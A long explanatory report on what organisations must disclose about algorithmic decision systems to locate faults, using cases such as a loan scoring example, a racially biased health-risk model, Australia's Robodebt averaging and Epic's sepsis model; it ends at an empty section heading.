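# Transparency of algorithmic decision-making: what must be disclosed to find where a decision went wrong

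## What does it mean for an algorithmic decision to be transparent?

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of information about software that scores, ranks or makes decisions about people, and about how organisations use it. Banks use such software on loan applications, employers on job candidates, and welfare offices on benefit claims. Some of it follows rules that programmers wrote, and some applies a statistical model derived from past cases. Organisations can now also give a case file to a language model, the technology behind chatbots, and ask for an assessment. The term *algorithmic decision-making system*, or *the system* for short, covers all of these.

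People often demand transparency because they believe a decision was wrong. A wrong refusal looks much the same to the person who receives it, whatever caused it. The model may have learned a bad pattern, or the organisation may have given it an outdated income figure, set the approval threshold too high or instructed its staff poorly. Finding the fault requires information about the part of the process where it occurred, so it helps to name the parts.

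### One loan, from application to letter

In an invented example, a woman in the United States applies to a bank for a car loan. She enters her income, her job and how long she has lived at her address. The bank adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing, and runs everything through a scoring system it bought from another firm, the *provider*. The provider built the system by fitting a model to the records of earlier borrowers to predict something measurable, such as a payment more than ninety days late. This measurable quantity, the *target variable*, stands in for what the bank cares about, which is whether the loan will be profitable.

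The system gives each application a score, in this example between 0 and 100, and the bank, as the *deployer*, decides what to do with it. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores below 60, approves everyone who scores 70 or above, and passes the rest to a loan officer. Here 60 and 70 are *thresholds*, scores at which the treatment of a person changes. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, calls the zone between them a "gray band".

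The applicant scores 64. An officer reads her file, dislikes that she recently changed jobs twice, and turns her down. The bank has 30 days after her application is complete to notify her, and it sends her a letter with reasons. She may ask the bank to reconsider. If she borrows elsewhere and repays on time, the bank will probably never find out that it misjudged her. She is the *affected person*. The *decision process* is everything from the collection of her data to the final effect on her, and the system is one part of it.

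The rules on what goes into the letter already distinguish decisions made by software from those made by staff. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. If she had scored 55, the bank would have to name factors that the system scored. If she had scored 75 and an officer had still refused her, the bank would have to name factors that the officer reviewed, even if the same facts had also entered the score. In the gray band, the reasons must come from both. But the bank need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, and it can leave out its thresholds.

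A benefit decision has mostly the same parts. The system may be a simple program that compares a household's income with a legal limit. That limit then serves as the threshold, and there is no target variable because the program doesn't predict anything. The decision still involves a caseworker, a letter and a route of appeal.

### Three things an organisation can disclose

*System disclosure* covers the software itself: its code, model, training data and test results. *Context disclosure* covers how the software is used. For the loan, it would include the purpose, the legal basis, the sources of the inputs, the two thresholds, the instructions to loan officers, how often officers depart from the score, and what happens to appeals and to the people concerned. The third kind of information is the grounds for a single decision: this applicant's inputs, her score, the officer's assessment of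 her file and the reasons given for the decision.

The model, the procedure around it and the applicant's record can each be at fault while the others are sound. If the bank raises its lower threshold from 60 to 65, an applicant with 64 points is refused automatically instead of getting a hearing before a loan officer. The code hasn't changed, so an expert with complete access to the model would find nothing new in it. A bank can also have sensible thresholds and well-trained officers but a model that gives people who move house often scores that are too low. And if the credit bureau has mixed up the applicant's file with a namesake's, she needs to see her own record, because general descriptions of the software and the procedure may be accurate and still not help her.

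The most basic piece of context is that a system was involved at all. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62 percent of Facebook users did not know that the company selected which posts appeared in their feed. The chapter also mentions reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was rejecting many applicants for their own vacancies. Loan applicants, too, may not know whether a person, a fixed rule, a learned model or some combination turned them down.

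An organisation can disclose only the information it holds. The provider knows how it trained the model but may never learn what thresholds the bank uses, and the bank may never have seen the training data. The European Union's AI Act gives the two roles separate duties, but Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) observe in *Transparency as Answerability* that the roles are rarely clearly separated in practice, because organisations adapt systems after delivery and sometimes use systems they built themselves.

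Sources define these terms differently, which causes some confusion. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) also separates context from system (and adds levels for the model and the dataset), but it uses "context" to mean society and the environment, including labour practices, and lists a system's intended purposes under "system". A supplier could therefore complete every context item in the standard without disclosing any of the thresholds the bank uses.

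### Transparency, explainability and accountability

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, distinguishes transparency, explainability and accountability, three terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, and explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision. NIST uses a further term, interpretability, for "why", meaning what the output signifies to the person using it. According to NIST, accountability presupposes transparency.

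Transparency and explainability can exist separately. Suppose a bank has a tool that shows its engineers how each input moved an applicant's score, but gives applicants no access to it. The decision is explainable but opaque to the applicant. Another bank may publish its code, thresholds and error rates, yet use a model so complex that nobody can say how it arrived at a particular score. That decision is transparent but not explainable. Not every scholar separates the two terms. *State of the Evidence*, a research review by Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), quotes the Dutch scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, for whom transparency requires both that outsiders can access the code and data and that a person can understand the explanation of the result. By his definition, the second bank's decision is not transparent. Keeping the terms separate is more useful for locating faults, because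 a failure to disclose and a failure to understand call for different remedies.

Following a framework by Mark Bovens, Valderrama and colleagues describe accountability as a relation in which an organisation has to describe and justify its use of a system to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament, and can face sanctions for misuse. Disclosure supports accountability but cannot replace it, since a bank might publish proof that its model misjudges a whole group of borrowers and carry on lending as before. NIST also notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

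### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in algorithmic decisions, in an account that Valderrama and colleagues summarise and much later work relies on. The first is deliberate secrecy, which organisations use to protect trade or state secrets, respect privacy or stop people from gaming the rules. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the complexity of the systems themselves, when a model combines so many variables in such complicated ways that people cannot follow how it works.

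Disclosure removes secrecy more or less by definition, and the open question is when secrecy is justified. It does much less about technical illiteracy. The loan applicant wouldn't understand the source code unless someone competent read it for her. Grimmelikhuijsen accounts for this by including access for independent outside experts in his definition of transparency. This demands less than publication and is probably more useful.

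Complexity, the third kind of opacity, is the hardest to address through disclosure. Even if a bank published every number inside a large model, an expert might still be unable to trace why it produced a score of 64. But if the bank releases test results and outcomes, people can count how many good borrowers the model turned away without following its inner workings. Simple rule-based programs mostly avoid this kind of opacity, so when claimants can't tell how a benefit program based on written rules works, the cause is more likely to be secrecy or illiteracy.

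*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules no one can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are clear but make no sense to the reader. Credit rules, for example, require a lender to name the factor that actually counted in its decision, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The official example is "age of automobile". The applicant can understand that reason without knowing why the lender thought it relevant. The people who chose the factor have to explain why, because examining the model more closely will not reveal it.

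### From credit notices to "algorithmic transparency"

Consumer lending in the US began to move from the personal judgement of loan officers towards data and automated assessment more than fifty years ago, according to testimony before the House Financial Services Committee (2021). Congress soon passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and, in 1974, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics (*Black Loans Matter*, 2020). Amendments in 1976 required lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Those reasons had to be specific to the refusal, so a description of the lender's general policies was not enough, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023).

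Legislators wanted these notices to deter discrimination, on the theory that a lender who must explain itself is less likely to discriminate. They also wanted to educate consumers, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies as a primary goal in the legislative record. These aims conflict slightly. Deterrence requires a true account of what the lender relied on, whether or not the applicant can change it, while education requires one that she can understand and preferably act on. A single short letter had to serve both aims, and the tension between them remains.

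Calls for disclosure spread to web search engines around 2000. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" appears in a 2012 paper on Klout, a score of people's online influence, and became popular in the mid-2010s, largely through Nicholas Diakopoulos, a journalism scholar who studied how reporters investigate algorithms. After running nine focus groups with people from US newsrooms and universities, he and Michael Koliska defined an organisation as transparent when it tells people with a stake in an algorithm enough about it for them to monitor, test or criticise it, or to intervene. Valderrama and colleagues note that others have since borrowed this definition.

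Although the study concerned software that writes and selects news, its results also apply to lending. The participants identified many things a newsroom could disclose about the data, the model, its inferences and the interface, but they saw few incentives for organisations to do so and worried about overwhelming readers with detail. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos stressed the finding that people are deeply involved in algorithmic systems and that a disclosure must include them as essential context. People have therefore argued for disclosing context for about as long as the term has been in popular use.

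### Seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the ideal of transparency and list ten of its limits. They argue that each step in the reasoning behind it can fail: that observing a system yields insight, that insight yields the knowledge needed to govern the system, and that seeing more therefore makes it easier to hold somebody to account.

People can see how a system is built and still not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with total access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay. The volume of material can hide what matters, as when an organisation answers a request for records by printing out hundreds of reams of paper. Even a complete copy of the code and training data goes out of date as a system learns or its users change. Exposure may also change nothing, and companies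 that trade in personal data have survived a good deal of it. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system, at the connections between software, staff and institutions, instead of only inside it.

Some of these examples are stronger arguments against disclosure than others. The reams of paper are a reason to ask for something more specific. The photo app illustrates Burrell's third source of opacity, since the engineers had the skill they needed and nothing was kept secret from them. This example is strong evidence that access to a model will not locate every fault, but it gives little reason to oppose disclosing how a bank uses its scores. The data traders are the hardest case, because no improvement in what they disclose would reduce the problem.

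The usual reply is that transparency depends on who needs to know what. *Transparency for whom?*, by Van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues, gives an invented case in which a bank takes a few minutes to refuse life insurance to a woman named Denise. One document could hardly serve the bank's engineers, Denise's lawyer and Denise herself, because they have different questions. The engineers want to know whether the data, the model or its use introduced a bias. The lawyer wants to know whether the decision was justified. Among the personal features the system used, he finds membership of a Facebook group that campaigns for genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans, which suggests to him that the system was using genetic information by proxy. Denise asks what data the bank had, how it got there, and whether being a black woman counted against her. She calls the bank but gets no satisfactory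 answers, and the technical details only confuse her.

Brännström and colleagues read Ananny and Crawford as critics of transparency that names no audience and no question. They treat transparency as a relation between a system and the legitimate questions of a particular role. They note that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a process, not an algorithm. Their reply deals well with the objections about the volume of information and people's ability to understand it, but it depends heavily on which questions count as legitimate. They propose that a person's questions derive from her rights and duties. If so, where the law gives her few rights, she has few questions that anyone must answer, and a system could count as transparent to her even if she learns very little about it.

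It does not address power either. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 paper, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and that such an audience needs more than answers. The lawyer in the insurance case can act on a suspicious feature because anti-discrimination law gives him a way to challenge it. Denise could do much less with the same list and no lawyer.

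## Where can an algorithmic decision go wrong?

Errors can enter while people design a system, build it or use it, as Krafft and Zweig (2019) note in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations. Tracing a particular fault usually requires dividing the process into smaller steps. An organisation chooses an aim and a target variable. Developers then collect past cases and fit a model, or turn written rules into code. The organisation sets thresholds and obtains data about each person, and its staff act on the results, which may become data for the next version.

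People may disagree about which step failed. Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, argues that the location of an error depends on how widely one defines the system. In one of his examples, the airline TUI's software treated passengers registered as "Miss" as children and counted about 77 pounds for each instead of about 152, so the airline miscalculated its flight loads. A programmer might call this a bug. British air accident investigators attributed it to cultural differences in how people understand the word "Miss", which places the fault in the assumptions behind the code rather than in the code itself.

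The disagreement matters less if the aim is to repair something. For each step, one can ask whether changing that step alone would have made the result right. Several steps may pass this test. TUI could have fixed the problem either by changing the weight it assigned to "Miss" or by recording passengers' ages.

### The aim and the target variable

The typical fault at this point is a target that tracks the aim well for some people and badly for others.

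The best-known example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that health systems and insurers used to select patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

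Outside researchers usually see only the results of a commercial model. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its target variable and the patients' later health and costs, all from one large academic hospital. Their sample, from 2013 to 2015, included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the model's score for enrolment in a care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors to consider whether the programme would help them.

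The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. If the score had measured need equally well in both groups, these patients would have been about equally ill.

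To measure how the gap affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The target variable caused the gap. The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's costs in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way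 doctors perceive Black patients. People who receive less care cost less, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. The developer had left race out of the inputs, so a reviewer who checked only the inputs would have missed the problem.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. This is strong evidence that the target was responsible. A hospital could not expect to reach the simulation's 46.5 percent by changing the target, because the simulation ranked patients partly by their actual health during the year, which nobody knows when the model scores them.

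Predicting costs was defensible because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. The model was fine by that standard. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 percent. Their figures therefore describe a model of the 2010s and are weak evidence about what any hospital uses today.

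One line disclosing that the score predicted next year's medical spending would have given doctors a reason to be suspicious. Confirming the suspicion also required comparing the scores with a separate measure of what the algorithm was meant to assess, in this case the patients' health.

### Training data

The past cases used to build a model may leave out some kinds of people it will later assess, or may come from unusual times. If a provider fits a credit model to loans from years when jobs were plentiful, the model may underestimate how often people fall behind on payments in a recession.

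The recorded answers that a model learns from can be wrong too. Some models learn to imitate the judgement of staff instead of predicting an outcome, which the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats as a separate form of automation. If a school trains a program on essays that its teachers have graded, and the teachers tend to mark down an unfamiliar style, the program will probably do the same. It would still do well on the school's tests, because it agrees with the teachers.

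To find such faults, an outsider needs to know whom the data cover, when and where they were collected, and who supplied the answers that the model learned to reproduce. The size of the dataset, which developers often report, is much less informative.

### The model and the code

Programmers sometimes make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, and then the software applies a different policy from the one officials adopted. The same textbook chapter points out that policies are often vague, and that a programmer who has to settle an unclear point ends up making policy without the authority to do so. Bugs can also do great harm. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the basis of flawed software.

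For rule-based programs, the most useful disclosure is the code alongside the written rules, with test cases whose correct answers are known. Someone who understands benefit law can then work through a few households' cases by hand and compare the results with the program's.

Learned models have no written policy to compare with the code. They typically go wrong by relying on a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data but is of little use in practice. For example, a model that warns of an infection may use orders for antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the warning only repeats what the doctor suspected. A list of inputs would reveal this if it included when each input becomes available. Validation results, including error rates by group, can show that a model does badly even if nobody can explain why.

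### Thresholds

A poorly chosen threshold can do harm even if the scores are accurate. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues used percentile thresholds. If a hospital recalculates these every year, a cut-off at the 97th percentile always selects 3 percent of patients, however ill the population is. This makes sense for a programme with a fixed number of places, but a patient can fall below the cut-off because other patients became sicker, even if her own health stayed the same.

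Fixed cutoff scores have a different weakness, because an update to the model can change who falls below them. Suppose the provider of the bank's credit model releases an update that lowers most applicants' scores by five points, and the bank keeps refusing everyone below 60. Refusals will rise although neither the applicants nor the bank's stated policy has changed. The provider may have tested the update carefully, and the bank may have had good reasons for choosing 60.

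To show where a decision went wrong, an organisation should disclose a dated history of its thresholds and model versions. It should also disclose how many people fall just below each threshold and what mistakes it would make if the threshold were higher or lower.

### Data about the person

A system may receive an outdated or mistaken record, or its form may have no room for an important fact. The textbook chapter describes a system that assessed whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. A human reader would have understood the situation at once, but the software could use only what the field allowed.

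Accurate data can also lead to false conclusions, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. It used no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes the procedure. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded money back.

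Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing and correctly reporting no income. Her tax record correctly shows $26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. Under a simplified rule that pays $600 a fortnight minus 50 cents for every dollar earned, the calculation entitles her to only $100 for each of those fortnights. It therefore produces a debt of $500 for each one, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

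The software ran as written. The tax record is accurate, the arithmetic is correct, and the annual total matches what she earned. The method would give the right answer for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed government data for the public inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, as ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports. Many people, like the woman in the example, also received benefits for only part of a year.

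The legal assumption was also wrong. To claim money back, the department had to establish that a person had received too much in a particular fortnight, which it could not do from an annual figure. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, officials had used averaging before, but relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made it routine and required recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

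Under Robodebt, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). In June 2026 a federal judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

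Publishing the code would probably have helped less than one might expect, because critics were already attacking the averaging by the end of 2016, and Whiteford warned about it in 2017. But they did not have the government's own legal advice. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had received advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The inquiry found that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles.

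The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme but didn't uncover this either, and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

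The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that address these gaps. It wanted departments to explain to the public in plain language how automated decisions work and to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted them to attach legal advice to proposals for ministers and to document the assumptions and data sources behind new compliance measures. The last two would have been the most useful here. If departments had been required to document evidence that earnings were steady, somebody would have had to look for it and would have found hardly any.

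### From the place of training to the place of use

A model may work well where its developers tested it and badly elsewhere. Krafft and Zweig describe a test by the Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs that looks for early signs of neurological diseases in speech. The company had trained the model on native English speakers with a particular dialect. The speakers with Alzheimer's had trouble finding words, so the model associated short pauses with the disease. It later gave false positives for people who paused because they were less familiar with English or the dialect.

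Hospitals had a similar experience on a much larger scale with a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers pointed out in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) that evidence of its accuracy came largely from confidential company documents that had not been peer reviewed.

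Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. They used a standard measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Epic's figures were between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

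The model performed worse in practice than its AUC might lead one to expect. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

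Epic and the researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. Timing also mattered, because a prediction is easier and less useful once clinicians have begun to act. The 2021 result was therefore partly due to a problem with the target variable. A hospital given only the figure "0.76 to 0.83" could not have known this. It also needed Epic's definition of sepsis and the point in time at which Epic had counted a prediction as successful.

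Differing definitions of sepsis explain only part of the variation in the model's accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model at four health systems using the same definition of sepsis and still found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The remaining variation must come largely from differences between the hospitals, such as their patients and record-keeping.

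Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters and found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems.

| Version of the Epic model | AUC reported by the developer | AUC measured at hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in the 2021 study; 0.65–0.84 at four health systems in the 2026 study |
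| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems in the 2026 study |

The developer's figures for the second version proved much more accurate than those for the first. The study cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic employees as its source for the second version's figures, which suggests that the model has improved more than the developer's disclosure about it.

The averages also hide large differences between health systems. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher threshold from another hospital could miss many more patients than it expected. Even with the right local threshold, 74 to 87 percent of flagged encounters involved no sepsis. The evaluation also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using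 scores at that stage. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. Publishing the results, along with the definition of the outcome, the threshold and the excluded cases, is the disclosure most likely to expose a poor fit. It would be especially useful at the more than 100 health care organisations that Epic says were still using the original version in August 2025.

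### What staff do with the result

Staff can follow a bad score or disregard a good one. If seven of eight alerts are false, nurses and doctors will probably start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Staff can end up following bad scores when an organisation expects them to correct the system but gives them little reason or opportunity to do so.

In the health-care study, doctors saw additional information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, close to the 17.7 percent among those with scores high enough for automatic selection. The doctors' judgement therefore apparently did little to offset the fault in the target. The score may have influenced them, or they may have lacked the time or the places in the programme to act differently, but the enrolment figures alone are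 not enough to tell.

Staff instructions and counts of overrides show what happens between the score and the decision. Investigating a single case also requires a *decision log*, the stored record of the inputs, the model version, the score, what staff did and the result. Organisations have to plan for this in advance. If the bank overwrites an applicant's score every month, it can't disclose the old one later, even if it has a duty to. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes producing and preserving evidence of how software behaved as a core problem in making it accountable.

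### Effects on later data

Decisions change the data that organisations later use to judge or retrain a system. If police send more patrols to districts where a model predicts crime, officers will probably record more offences there, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction. In lending, the distortion comes from missing data, because the bank's records never show wrongful refusals as errors.

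Evaluations can also be misleading when a system works. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, a simple evaluation will count the alert as false. An organisation can reduce this problem by running a model for a while without showing staff the scores. The four health systems did this with Epic's original model after switching to the new one. A bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold and see how many repay, though it would have to accept some losses.

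Outsiders can detect such effects only if the organisation discloses which outcomes it records, whose outcomes are missing, and which training cases an earlier version of the system influenced.

If a system treats one group of people worse than another, the cause may be the target, the training data, the threshold or the staff. The symptoms in the following table therefore only suggest where to look first, and the disclosures make it possible to check whether the fault is there.

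| Fault | Visible symptom | Revealing disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The target variable is a poor substitute for the aim | People with the same score differ in actual need or merit | The target, the reasons for choosing it, and a comparison of scores with a second measure of the aim |
| The training data omit some people or contain bad answers | The system does badly for unfamiliar cases, or repeats old complaints about staff | Whom the data cover, when and where they come from, and who supplied the answers |
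| The code departs from the rules, or the model relies on a misleading pattern | Results contradict written policy, or warnings come after staff have already acted | Code beside the written rules, test cases, validation results, and inputs with the time each becomes available |
| The threshold is badly chosen or out of date | Refusals or alerts jump although the people assessed have not changed | Dated thresholds and model versions, with the expected errors at other thresholds |
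| The data about a person are wrong, incomplete or unable to support the conclusion | Payslips or other documents contradict the decision | The person's inputs, their sources and the periods they cover, the assumptions applied to them, and the legal basis |
| The model does not fit the place of use | Local results fall short of the developer's figures | A local validation with the definition of the outcome, the threshold and the exclusions |
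| Staff rely on the system too much or too little | Staff almost never depart from the score, or ignore most alerts | Staff instructions, override counts and decision logs |
| Decisions distort later data | The system appears accurate, but nobody knows what happened to the people it turned away | Which outcomes are missing, which cases the system influenced, and results from silent runs or random exceptions |

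## What does disclosure about the system itself reveal?

Suppose the bank and its provider let an investigator see everything about the software that gave the loan applicant 64 points, but nothing about how the bank uses it. The investigator could ask for the source code, the parameters (the numbers the model learned from past cases), the training data or a description of it, the stated objective, the validation results and the version history. Each can expose only some faults, and several are of little use alone.

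### The algorithm, its code and a single run

People who ask to see "the algorithm" may want different things. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the input data and the hardware.

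Creel wrote about scientific software, but the distinction also applies to decisions about people. Robodebt's averaging was a fault in the algorithm, and anyone who knew the rule could find it by working through the calculation by hand. A description of the algorithm would not reveal a programming mistake, because it covers only what the programmers intended. In Creel's example from cosmology, scientists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors. Nobody in the field had known about the errors because both packages had been returning plausible numbers. A benefits agency could run the same kind of check by having two teams program its rules independently.

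If the credit bureau mixed up files, only a record of the system's run for that applicant would show it. Such records matter even more with language models, which can give different answers to the same case file, so an investigator who repeats the request later may not get the answer the caseworker saw.

Creel also uses run transparency to cover biased input data. Some American courts use risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed, and an investigator couldn't detect this from the algorithm or the code. A log of the defendant's run wouldn't be enough either, because it would only list the earlier arrests, and that list would be accurate. The investigator would also have to know how the police came to make those arrests.

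A learned model involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. A provider may understand the first completely but be unable to describe the second. If it publishes only the first, outsiders find out how it made the model but hardly anything about how the model treats applicants.

### Code, parameters and training data

The code of a rule-based program contains the policy. The code of a learned model may only multiply each input by a number from a separate file and add up the results. Suppose the bank's model uses just two inputs, income in thousands of dollars and years at the current address. The applicant earns $30,000 and has lived at her address for two years. With one set of parameters, her score is

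20 + (1 × 30) + (7 × 2) = 64,

and a loan officer reads her file. With another set, it is

20 + (1.2 × 30) + (1 × 2) = 58,

and the bank refuses her automatically. The code is identical in both cases.

In a model this small, the parameters are also easy to interpret. The first set gives seven points for each year at an address, so with one year instead of two the applicant would have scored 57. An investigator would see that the model gives lower scores to people who have moved recently. But the parameters don't show whether seven points is too many, because that depends on how often people who move fail to repay.

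Nobody can read a large model this way, but an investigator who has its parameters can run it on invented applicants and see the results.

When an organisation uses a language model, the organisation's code may do little more than send the case file and written instructions, called a prompt, to the model's provider. The prompt is then the closest thing to a written policy, and publishing the code without it would be nearly useless.

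Training data show which cases a model learned from, but not what it learned from them. A model can score a group accurately even if the data include few of its members, provided they resemble everyone else in the ways that matter for the prediction. A gap in the data is therefore a reason to test the model on that group, but does not by itself show a fault. The *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* by Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov (2023) similarly warns that code may be completely useless without the data and the infrastructure around it.

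Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code it needed to investigate a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the reporters sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiations. The reporters got the training data because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

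With all three, the journalists could prove ethnic and gender discrimination and show how it worked inside the model, as they explain in an account published by the Pulitzer Center. With the model file alone, they could have scored invented people but wouldn't have known how many real claimants resembled them. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so the most useful document, a comparison of results by group, did not exist until outsiders produced it.

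The French family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a model to help select households for checks. In January 2026 it published the model's source code for the first time. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing the agency, welcomed this but objected that transparency alone was not enough. The group's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that it had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. That study may not apply to the published code, which belongs to a new model from which CNAF says it excluded the most sensitive variables. Readers of the code can check which variables the new model uses, but they would need a new study of the same kind to know whether the discrimination has stopped.

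### The stated objective

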